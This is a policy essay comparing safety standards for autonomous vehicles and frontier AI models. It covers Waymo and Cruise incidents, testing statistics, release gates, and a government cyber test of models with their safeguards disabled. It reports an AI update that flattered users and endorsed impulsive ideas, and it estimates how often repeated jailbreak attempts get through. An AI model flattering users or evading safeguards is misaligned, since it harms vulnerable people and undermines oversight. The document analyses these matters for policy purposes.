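In 2022 Waymo researchers made this stricter kind of comparison in simulation. They reconstructed a small set of fatal crashes from Arizona and replaced the driver who had to react with a model of a sober person who never looks away from the danger. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%, a much narrower lead than the software had over ordinary drivers.

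In its October report, *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubted that the American results would carry over to the city's complicated streets. The committee had heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the companies' safety claims. The government can't permit a driverless passenger service in London unless Transport for London, the local authority, consents. Britain can therefore judge these services city by city, although Transport for London has yet to publish how it will decide.

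### How small a group a good average can hide

Simple arithmetic shows when an average can conceal a loss. Suppose a group accounted for a share *s* of the crashes that human drivers would have had, and the total falls by a proportion *r*. Even if every remaining crash involved that group, its crashes could not exceed 1 − *r* of the old total. So the group can be worse off only if

*s* < 1 − *r*

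| Measured reduction | A group can be worse off only if its share of human drivers' crashes was below |
|---|---|
| 35% (all crashes, San Francisco) | 65% |
| 68% (all crashes, IIHS) | 32% |
| 82% (injury crashes, Waymo) | 18% |
| 93% (injury crashes with pedestrians, Waymo) | 7% |

A large improvement is therefore strong evidence that no large group is worse off, but weak evidence about small groups. Suppose wheelchair users would have been involved in 2% of the 1,026 injury crashes expected from human drivers, or about 20. If they were involved in more than 20 of Waymo's 185, they would be worse off, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. Figures for pedestrians as a whole help but are not conclusive, because children, blind people and wheelchair users may each account for less than 7% of pedestrian crashes.

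There is no evidence that Waymo has made wheelchair users less safe, and a system that avoids nine in ten pedestrian crashes probably avoids most crashes with wheelchair users too. But RoSPA's request for separate figures is worth meeting even when the overall results are excellent. Averages can also hide failures in rare situations, and several of the best-known failures of self-driving cars happened in situations too rare to noticeably affect an average.

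### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, and the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. In December Waymo issued a recall to update the software in about 3,000 vehicles.

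The district reported further cases after the update, including one in January 2026. Federal investigators found that the car in that case had stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The system had detected its limit and passed the decision to a person, in line with principle 9.

The average would never have shown this, because the cars had not hit any children and the passes added nothing to the crash figures. A floor based on injuries would have missed it for the same reason, although children getting off a bus are clearly a vulnerable group. A floor that also counted traffic offences and near misses could have detected it, which is why RoSPA wants companies to be required to report near misses. Even then, a fair test would have to account for how many stopped buses the cars had met. Human drivers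 also pass school buses, often enough that the Austin district puts cameras on its buses to fine them.

Limiting the settings in which the cars can drive fits the problem best. Before launch, a regulator could have required them to pass a series of staged tests of stopping for a school bus. After the cars failed to stop for buses, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep them off the road while buses were running, but the company refused. Waymo's figures imply that such a pause would lead to about three more injury crashes for every million miles that human drivers covered instead. The pause would still cause far fewer extra crashes than withdrawing the cars altogether, which the hardest-setting standard would require.

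British drivers may pass a stopped school bus if they take care. A car that had learned only British rules would be dangerous in Austin, and one that had learned only Texan rules might stop in the middle of a British road for no reason other drivers could see. Principle 10's requirement to suit the territory would deal with both problems.

### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child during drop-off near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car, had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

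If the model is right, the child was better off with a computer driving. But the model compares the car with a human driver going at the same speed. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars and children outside a school might have been doing 10 miles an hour before anyone ran out. The federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for the place and the time of day.

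Neither the average nor the floor is useful for judging a single crash. With a few hundred million miles of data, a regulator could compare how often self-driving cars and human drivers hit children, which would show whether children are better off. The setting limit is more practical here, because school locations and hours are known in advance. A permit could require lower speeds outside schools during those hours, which would protect children without banning the cars from the street.

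### Emergency scenes

By August 2023 San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year in which driverless cars got in its way, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine or driving into a closed-off street. The London Assembly's committee heard evidence of similar encounters with emergency crews.

Crash statistics leave out most of this harm. If a stalled robotaxi holds up an ambulance for four minutes and the patient dies, the death doesn't appear as a road casualty. The British floor doesn't cover the patient either, because it protects "any group of road users" and someone waiting at home for an ambulance isn't using the road. An average could include such deaths, but only if somebody traced each delay to its effect on the patient.

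Limiting where or when the car drives doesn't help much either, because a fire can break out on any street at any hour. Principle 8 of the draft therefore makes safe interaction with the emergency services, including obeying their instructions, a separate requirement. In effect, Britain is applying the hardest-setting standard by asking every vehicle to handle one hard situation.

A widespread emergency is harder still. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and the company suspended its service. The cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they often sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them. A test of one car at one dark junction would not have shown this backlog, so a regulator would need to test how much human help the whole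 fleet needs.

### The Cruise dragging case

The most damaging case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and followed its usual procedure of pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

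Cruise had earlier reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles, so it would have passed an average-use test. The floor would not have stopped it either, because human drivers seriously injure so few pedestrians over a few million miles that one case more or fewer can't show whether the vehicles are safer or more dangerous. The Law Commissions' second option, which compares the vehicle with a driver who never causes an accident, would at least have assigned the harm correctly, since the first impact was the other driver's fault but no careful person would have driven off with someone under the car.

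Limiting the cars to certain roads, hours or weather would not have helped, because this situation can follow a crash anywhere. A test of what the car does after hitting somebody would have caught the fault, but only if it included a person trapped underneath. Likewise, the hardest-setting standard protects people only in the hard settings that someone has thought to test. After the crash, Cruise could correct the fault in all of its cars, and it recalled 950 of them in November. That supports the argument that experience on the road improves the software, but the correction came only after the woman under the car had been harmed.

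California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, partly because, it said, the company had not at first shown it the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. A regulator that checks for harm after release, as Britain plans to do for both its average and its floor, can rely only on what it learns about each incident. The UN regulation requires cars to record safety data, and regulators would be better protected if they could read those recordings directly instead of relying on the company's account.

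## How much testing each standard requires

Even a regulator with every recording may struggle to tell whether a system is safe enough, because serious harms are rare and the settings that matter most are often rare too. At the invented hospital, human interpreters cause one critical harm in every 2,000 encounters. At that rate, St James's Hospital in Dublin, which booked interpreters 9,382 times in a year, would take more than two years to record ten such harms. Even then, allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from half to almost double the recorded rate.

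### What a clean record proves

Suppose software interprets *n* conversations and none of them leads to harm. If each conversation has the same probability *p* of harm, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still plausible is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

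*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 conversations without harm, the true rate could still be 3 per 1,000, which is worse than the overall rate for the invented hospital's interpreters. Each harm observed raises the upper bound, to about 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two.

If 250 patients went through a pilot like Utah's AI prescription renewals and none came to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 3/250, or 1.2%. But 250 patients spread over the 191 drugs on Utah's list would average little more than one per drug, and one patient without harm rules out only harm rates above 95%. The pilot reportedly reviews 250 decisions in each class of drug, which is better. Even then, a drug that made up 2% of its class would account for only five of those decisions, and five decisions without harm rule out only rates above 45%. Regulators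 could pool the results if they assumed that the AI makes similar mistakes with similar drugs, but the pilot would be too small to test that assumption.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Finally, the rule assumes that the trials are independent. A barcode reader that misreads one product will probably misread it every time, so 2,500 checks of 100 different products may provide little more evidence than 100 checks.

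### Small groups need large samples

A group that makes up a share *s* of use supplies only *s* × *n* of the trials, so its upper bound is 3/(*s* × *n*). For a group with 2% of use, that is 50 times the overall bound. If 2% of a hospital's encounters were in Somali, 1,000 clean encounters would bring the overall bound down to 3 per 1,000, but the hospital would need 50,000 to reach the same bound for Somali speakers. At St James's, that would take more than five years.

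A group floor, which requires that no group be worse off, is hard to test because results vary by chance. Suppose a hospital compares software with its human interpreters across 20 language groups, and the two are equally good in every group. The software will look worse in about half the groups by chance. If the hospital treats each of those results as a breach, it will reject software that is no worse for anyone. If it waits for firm evidence of harm, it may never have enough data on the smallest groups.

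One solution is to set a margin in advance and require evidence that no group is worse off by more than that. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample needed, though.

### A test that a bad machine can pass

Wisconsin's test for dispensing machines, 2,500 audited checks with at least 99.8% accuracy, allows five errors. Whether a machine passes depends partly on luck.

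| True error rate | Errors expected in 2,500 checks | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 96% |
| 0.2% | 5 | 62% |
| 0.3% | 7.5 | 24% |
| 0.4% | 10 | 7% |

A machine that makes twice as many errors as the rule allows therefore passes about one time in 14, and a machine exactly at the limit fails more than a third of the time. The test is reasonable if each machine takes it only once. If a pharmacy could repeat it until the machine passed, a machine with a 0.4% error rate would have about an even chance of passing within ten attempts.

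The total also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose 50 of the 2,500 products are high-risk drugs such as insulin. The machine could get five of those wrong and still pass if it made no other mistakes. A machine that gets one in ten high-risk drugs wrong and everything else right would pass about 62% of the time, as often as one that gets 0.2% of all products wrong.

A separate pass mark for high-risk drugs would help, but the machine would have to check 1,500 of them without a mistake to show an error rate below 0.2%. The pharmacy would take about 75,000 ordinary checks to encounter that many. A pharmacist who tested the machine only on high-risk drugs would need just 1,500 checks.

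### Hundreds of millions of miles

Road deaths are far rarer than dispensing errors. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
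|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Smaller improvements take many more miles to prove, and a 5% reduction in deaths would need 215 billion.

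*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these rely on an approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which RAND calculated exactly, and it barely affects the 11 billion, because the cars would have about 100 deaths over that distance. The inaccuracy matters after the first few deaths, when the public will most want an answer. An exact calculation raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million after one death and 580 million after two.

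When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The same project, now Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Alphabet's chief executive said the total had passed 300 million by late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla announced only 10 million miles in December, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving. Even with no deaths, 10 million miles would leave an upper bound on the death rate about 27 times the human rate.

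Waymo has now driven RAND's minimum distance, but that doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The distance is enough only if nobody dies in a crash involving the cars, even one that another driver caused. RAND also used a national death rate for all roads, whereas Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and comes from cities with little snow. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant finding on deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

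Waymo also pools miles from every version of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. Pooling makes sense if each version is at least as good as the last. Otherwise a regulator would have to restart the count after a major update. Waymo (2026) reported a total of about 220 million miles through March, so the company added about 51 million in the next three months. At that pace, a new count would take 16 months to reach 275 million, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

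Dividing the miles by city causes the same problem. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles with no crash causing serious injury or death, which the company shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

### Why Britain set no numerical target

The British government considered setting a numerical target for self-driving vehicles, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, mainly for lack of evidence. Britain has no self-driving vehicles operating at scale, and the government expects trials and pilots to be too small, and to cover too little of the country, to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term.

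The government also couldn't find a sound benchmark. Some types of road are much safer than others, and there may not be enough data for each locality. Official statistics may miss some collisions, and data collection problems in some police forces have made regional figures unreliable. The government also worried about setting a bar so high that no vehicle could meet it. Collision figures also arrive too late, because officials have to authorise a vehicle before they can know how many people it will injure.

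Britain would require more test miles than RAND's American figures. Roughly 1,600 people a year die on British roads over some 330 billion vehicle miles, less than half the American rate, so a test without a death would have to cover more than 600 million miles.

These are good reasons not to make a number a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons to have no number later on. The transport secretary must report every year on whether the vehicles have made the roads safer, and will need a benchmark to do it. If the government chooses the benchmark after seeing the results, it could pick one that the vehicles already meet.

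### Choosing hard cases on purpose

A tester can study a rare setting by choosing cases from it instead of sampling at random. The World Health Organization's interpreting team did this when it chose speeches full of accents, figures and acronyms. At the invented hospital, a random sample of 6,000 encounters would include about 600 critical ones. The hospital could instead sample 600 critical encounters directly and skip the other 5,400.

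Such tests need especially few samples when a system is much worse than people. A hospital could have detected the gap between AI and professional translations of Somali discharge instructions by comparing about ten sections.

However, a hospital can't work out from a score on chosen cases how often the system will do harm in use. Suppose software fails 30% of a set of very hard conversations. Conversations that hard add 3 failures per 1,000 conversations if they make up 1% of use, and 30 if they make up 10%. The test doesn't measure how common they are, and it leaves out failures in easier conversations. A response marked as a failure also may not harm anyone, because a patient may ask again or a nurse may spot the mistake.

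The score also may not give the failure rate within the hard setting. It does if testers draw consent discussions at random from a hospital's records, at least for that hospital. If they pick discussions that an earlier version of the software failed on, the software will probably score worse than it would in ordinary consent work. Once developers have trained it on those discussions, it may score better. Testers can limit the effect of training by keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly, but they can still include only the kinds of difficulty they have thought of.

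### Simulation, driving tests and staged release

Simulation lets developers repeat dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona and put the software in the place of the driver who had started each one. It avoided every crash. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the miles driven on real roads can't yet provide. But the study used crashes that humans had, so it could not reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, such as dragging a pedestrian while pulling over. A simulated hospital conversation has a similar weakness if the actors speak more clearly than frightened patients do.

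Behavioural tests check whether a system acts as a good professional would. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval authority have adapted the framework that examiners use into a set of competencies for self-driving vehicles. The government expects to use these competencies first in commercial pilot schemes. An examiner can see in an afternoon whether a car gives cyclists enough room, but injury figures might take years to show a problem.

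A short test works for people partly because examiners can assume a lot about situations they didn't test. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat will also stop for one in a dinosaur costume. A computer driver may not, so an examiner can infer less from a pass about how it would handle those situations.

Staged release tests the AI in the real setting but limits how many people are exposed. A regulator can use the rule of three to decide how large each expansion should be. If *n* uses have caused no serious harm, the upper bound for the next *m* uses is about 3*m*/*n* harms. That is about six harms if the next stage has twice as many uses as the last, and about 30 if it has ten times as many, though the likely number is lower in both cases.

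Testing in small stages can still miss rare situations. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. It began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of freeway driving. Its cars then entered construction zones, and in May 2026 the company paused the service and made corrections. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

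The incidents near Burlingame caused no injuries or collisions. California acted before the problem showed up in the crash figures because it was watching for dangerous behaviour, which is more common than injury and therefore takes fewer miles to detect. A regulator that waited for a significant rise in serious crashes would have left the cars on the freeway much longer. But the earlier stages had not found the fault, and the first corrections had not fixed it.

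### Which standard costs least to check

The invented hospital gives a rough idea of the relative costs. If *h* and *a* are the rates of harm with humans and AI, the number of encounters the hospital needs with each, at the confidence and power in RAND's last row, is approximately

*n* ≈ 6.2 × (*h* + *a*) / (*h* − *a*)²

| Encounters compared | Harms per 1,000 with humans | Harms per 1,000 with AI | Encounters needed with each |
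|---|---|---|---|
| Critical only | 5 | 10 | 3,700 |
| Routine only | 2 | 1 | 19,000 |
| All | 2.3 | 1.9 | 160,000 |

The hardest-setting standard requires the least testing here. The hospital has to study only one setting and can choose cases from it. It can do this before release by having interpreters mark the software's translations of conversations the software took no part in. This would measure errors rather than harms, but a bad enough result would show that the software fails the standard. Showing that it passes takes more testing. To show a rate of harmful errors no higher than the interpreters' 5 per 1,000, the hospital would need to test about 600 critical conversations without finding one, and more if it found any.

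Average use requires the most testing because the gain in routine encounters and the loss in critical ones partly cancel out, leaving a difference of only 0.4 per 1,000. Detecting it would take 160,000 encounters, or 17 years at St James's. Much less testing is needed when a system is much better than people. At the injury-crash rates Waymo now reports, about two million miles would probably have been enough to show that its cars beat the average driver.

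Setting-by-setting permission requires about 23,000 encounters per setting in this example, but a hospital needs to test only the settings where it wants to use the software. The more settings it tests, the more likely it is to approve the software wrongly in at least one. If the software is just below the standard in ten settings and each test has a 5% chance of passing it wrongly, there is about a 40% chance that it passes at least one test. The hospital can check the software's performance in each setting before release, but it can't find out whether staff keep to the approved settings until they have the software.

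Only real use can fully show whether a system meets the average-use standard, because total harm depends on who uses the system and for what. Before release, a hospital can weight test results by the mix of encounters in its records, but this gives only a forecast, which leakage or a change in demand could make wrong.

A group floor has the same limitation and needs more data, since each group needs its own comparison. Testers can deliberately sample a small group before release, which may expose a serious weakness. But they can't learn from that sample whether the group's members will use the system for harder tasks than everyone else, or stop asking for a professional because the software is quicker.

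## What follows for the release of frontier models

A hospital can sample its own consultations to check how well its interpreting software works, but the company that made the underlying model usually can't. After a developer releases a frontier model, people soon use it to book appointments, draft wills, explain test results and keep lonely teenagers company, often through other firms' products. The developer may see the text passing through its servers, but it can't see whether a nurse read a translation before the patient took the tablet. Waymo, by contrast, owns its cars and records the streets they drive on.

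A developer doesn't know the mix of uses in advance, so it can't work out an average. It also doesn't control most of the settings where the model is used, so it can't easily limit the model to a few of them. In practice, developers mostly look at the hardest case, using *deployment gates*, which are tests or conditions that a model must meet before release, or before release to a given class of users.

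A general model has two hardest cases. One is the most dangerous user, who wants to make a weapon or break into a power company. The other is the most vulnerable user, who doesn't intend to hurt others but may be harmed by an answer. Safeguards for one case do little for the other, since refusing to discuss nerve agents won't help someone who is losing touch with reality. The formal release gates deal almost entirely with dangerous users.

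### Gates for the most dangerous user

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, bases release decisions on the harm a model could do if the most dangerous users had it. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model as one that could create new routes. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI won't release a High model until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

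The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses similar "critical capability levels" and includes one for harmful manipulation. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers manipulation, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the code decide how much of each risk is acceptable, and may release a model only if its risks stay within those limits.

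Anthropic has moved away from its promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to the research institute GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capabilities that call for stronger protection, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. But the company no longer commits to following all its recommendations if competitors don't, because a less careful competitor might then set the pace of development. Instead, it publishes a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision.

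The policy also lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. This argument depends on what would happen without the release, much like asking whether a patient would otherwise have had an interpreter. It is riskier here because five companies could all release their models, each reasoning that the other four would do the harm anyway. Anthropic requires its board and a separate trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument, and it promises to acknowledge when the total risk is high.

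None of these companies bases its release decisions on average use, although an average would often lead to the same decision. Suppose a model's medical advice saves 200 lives a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that the model helps somebody kill 50,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives a year, so the model fails the average-use standard as well. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 50 lives and the model passes. Nobody can measure which figure is right, because by the rule of three it would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance was below 0.1%. Companies can't wait for the harm, so they test for the dangerous capability.

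Dangerous users also search for the cases in which safeguards fail, whereas patients don't search for idioms that software mistranslates. A low failure rate across all users is therefore a poor guide to whether a determined user will get through. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who can try 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%.

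### What the British cyber test measured

These gates have faced their hardest test so far in cybersecurity. OpenAI places a model at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. In April 2025, a commentator complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

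OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical. So OpenAI can release a model even at the top level of danger. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs, and the company judges whether they are good enough.

The best outside evidence on the capability is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a British government body, built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its attempts that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

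The model's twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. Repeated runs against the same network don't measure what share of other companies' networks the model could break into.

The test conditions further limit what the result shows. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching for intruders, so the test couldn't show whether the model would have avoided detection. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. Most importantly, the institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

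The yearly harm from misuse can be broken down roughly as follows:

harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that succeed × damage from each success

The test provides evidence only about how often attempts succeed, and it probably overstates success against a company whose staff are watching. It doesn't show how many people will try or how often OpenAI's safeguards will stop them.

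There are still good reasons to test a model without its public safeguards. Some people use it that way, including some of the developer's own staff and the security professionals it approves. A thief who stole the model would too, and anyone who found a way round the safeguards would have at least part of the same capability. The test is direct evidence of what all of them could attempt. It also shows how much depends on the safeguards, because their failure would matter much less if the model couldn't break in even without them.

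A model that fails such a test may still be dangerous. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A weak performance in a test of dangerous capability helps the model get released, whereas in a driving test it keeps the candidate off the road, so testers have to try hard to make the model succeed.

The public could read the outside assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra only after the model's release. The institute tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published its safety report on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December. The two organisations may have exchanged information privately before the release.

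### The most vulnerable user

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the true figures could be quite different.

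These figures show how easily an average could hide harm to users in a crisis. If a new model gave better answers to 99.85% of users and dangerous ones to the rest, nearly every measure of overall quality would improve. The figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. People in a crisis turn to whatever is available, and some of these users may have had nobody else to talk to.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, including towards people's doubts and impulsive ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the trial users seemed to like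 it. OpenAI had judged the update by average use, and the people most at risk from a chatbot that agrees with them were too few to affect the average.

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

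Those protections include parental controls and a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, so that OpenAI can apply stricter rules to it. Age makes a fairly workable boundary because it stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas distress can emerge partway through. An adult may ask for help with a spreadsheet and mention an hour later that they have stopped sleeping and are receiving messages through the television. The same problem arises when a routine hospital call becomes an emergency, except that the hospital has an interpreter it can call.

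OpenAI tests its models on conversations with vulnerable users before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on users under 18 and on simulated conversations with people in mental distress. An October update on two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), adds a test called MentalHealthBench. But these tests are separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and none of the capabilities tracked in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) concerns distressed users. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, but it did not publish a score below which it would do so. Anthropic likewise reserves its scaling policy for catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

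Tests for vulnerable users exist, but there is no public release requirement with a pass mark. One possible requirement, adapted from the group floor, is that a new model must not respond worse to people in crisis than the model it replaces, by more than a margin set in advance. Developers already have the old model and the simulated conversations, so the comparison would take little extra work. It would have caught a sudden decline like the one in April 2025 if the simulations had included someone whom flattery could hurt. It wouldn't show whether the old model was good enough, because testers would have to give the same messages to trained crisis-line staff and compare the replies to learn that.

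By OpenAI's automated measure, an updated model responded as the company wanted in 91% of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm. We can't apply the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people a week, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty. A pass mark of 91% would therefore be meaningful only if the conversations stayed equally hard from one model to the next.

### Who checks that a professional is involved

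Models mostly replace professionals in cases like a clinic using one to explain a blood test or a tenant using one to answer an eviction notice, with no would-be attacker or person in crisis involved. Developers deal with these cases mainly through their terms of use.

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers to provide tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, law and housing without human review. The Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review a model's output in fields including law and healthcare before it reaches the public. This requirement applies to consumer products but not to services sold between businesses.

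On paper, this standard varies by setting, permitting assistance and restricting substitution. But the developer enforces it and has little means of doing so. It can close an account if it notices a breach, but a discharge summary that a doctor will correct may look the same, when it leaves the developer's servers, as one that nobody will read. The developer also earns money from both. If a hospital buys an interpreting app from another firm, the hospital's managers may never have seen the model developer's terms.

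The policies also fit poorly with how people use the products. OpenAI evaluates its models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria written with 262 doctors. That is a sensible test, since members of the public plainly do ask about their health. But someone who types in their age, symptoms and medicines and asks what to do will get a fairly tailored answer with no professional involved. A patient who acts on that answer is unlikely to distinguish it from licensed advice, though OpenAI could argue that it is information instead.

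Outside bodies enforce limits on a model's use better where they already regulate the work. American hospitals must offer a qualified interpreter whatever a developer's terms permit, and Utah can cancel its agreement with Doctronic. A medical board can discipline a doctor who signs notes without reading them. A tenant who uses a model for legal help at home has no comparable protection, because no institution has taken responsibility for doing that work properly. Requiring a lawyer's involvement won't provide the tenant with one, and a condition on the model's release can't fill this gap unless the developer also tests how well the model does the work.

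### One model, two sets of users

The furthest companies have gone in separating settings is to give different users different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI similarly vets security professionals before giving them a version that refuses less, and continues to monitor them.

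This is the split policy from the invented hospital, with the boundary drawn mainly around users. It has most of the parts that a limited permission needs, including a handover. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when Anthropic launched an earlier version, it routed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A person who asks about a dangerous subject can still get an answer, but from a model that could do less damage.

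Permissions also widen quickly for frontier models. Anthropic at first limited Mythos-level models to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company justified the change with new safeguards, which is better than widening access because nothing has gone wrong. But the decision then depends on how well the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them, and the company that wants to sell the model decides whether the evidence is good enough.

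Restricting a model to approved users is also only as reliable as the vetting. Approving a hospital's security team doesn't stop one of its members from misusing the model, or a thief from using that member's password. The developer can catch some of this through monitoring because the model runs on its own computers.

The separation protects against dangerous users but does almost nothing for the other groups. Fable is open to somebody in a psychotic episode and to a hospital that wants to use it for surgical consent in Somali. A developer could create tiers for these uses too. It might offer a medical version only to clinics that name the professional who reviews its output and allow occasional audits. That would give the developer some way to enforce its usage policies, but it would also mean more paperwork for small clinics.

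### Downloadable weights

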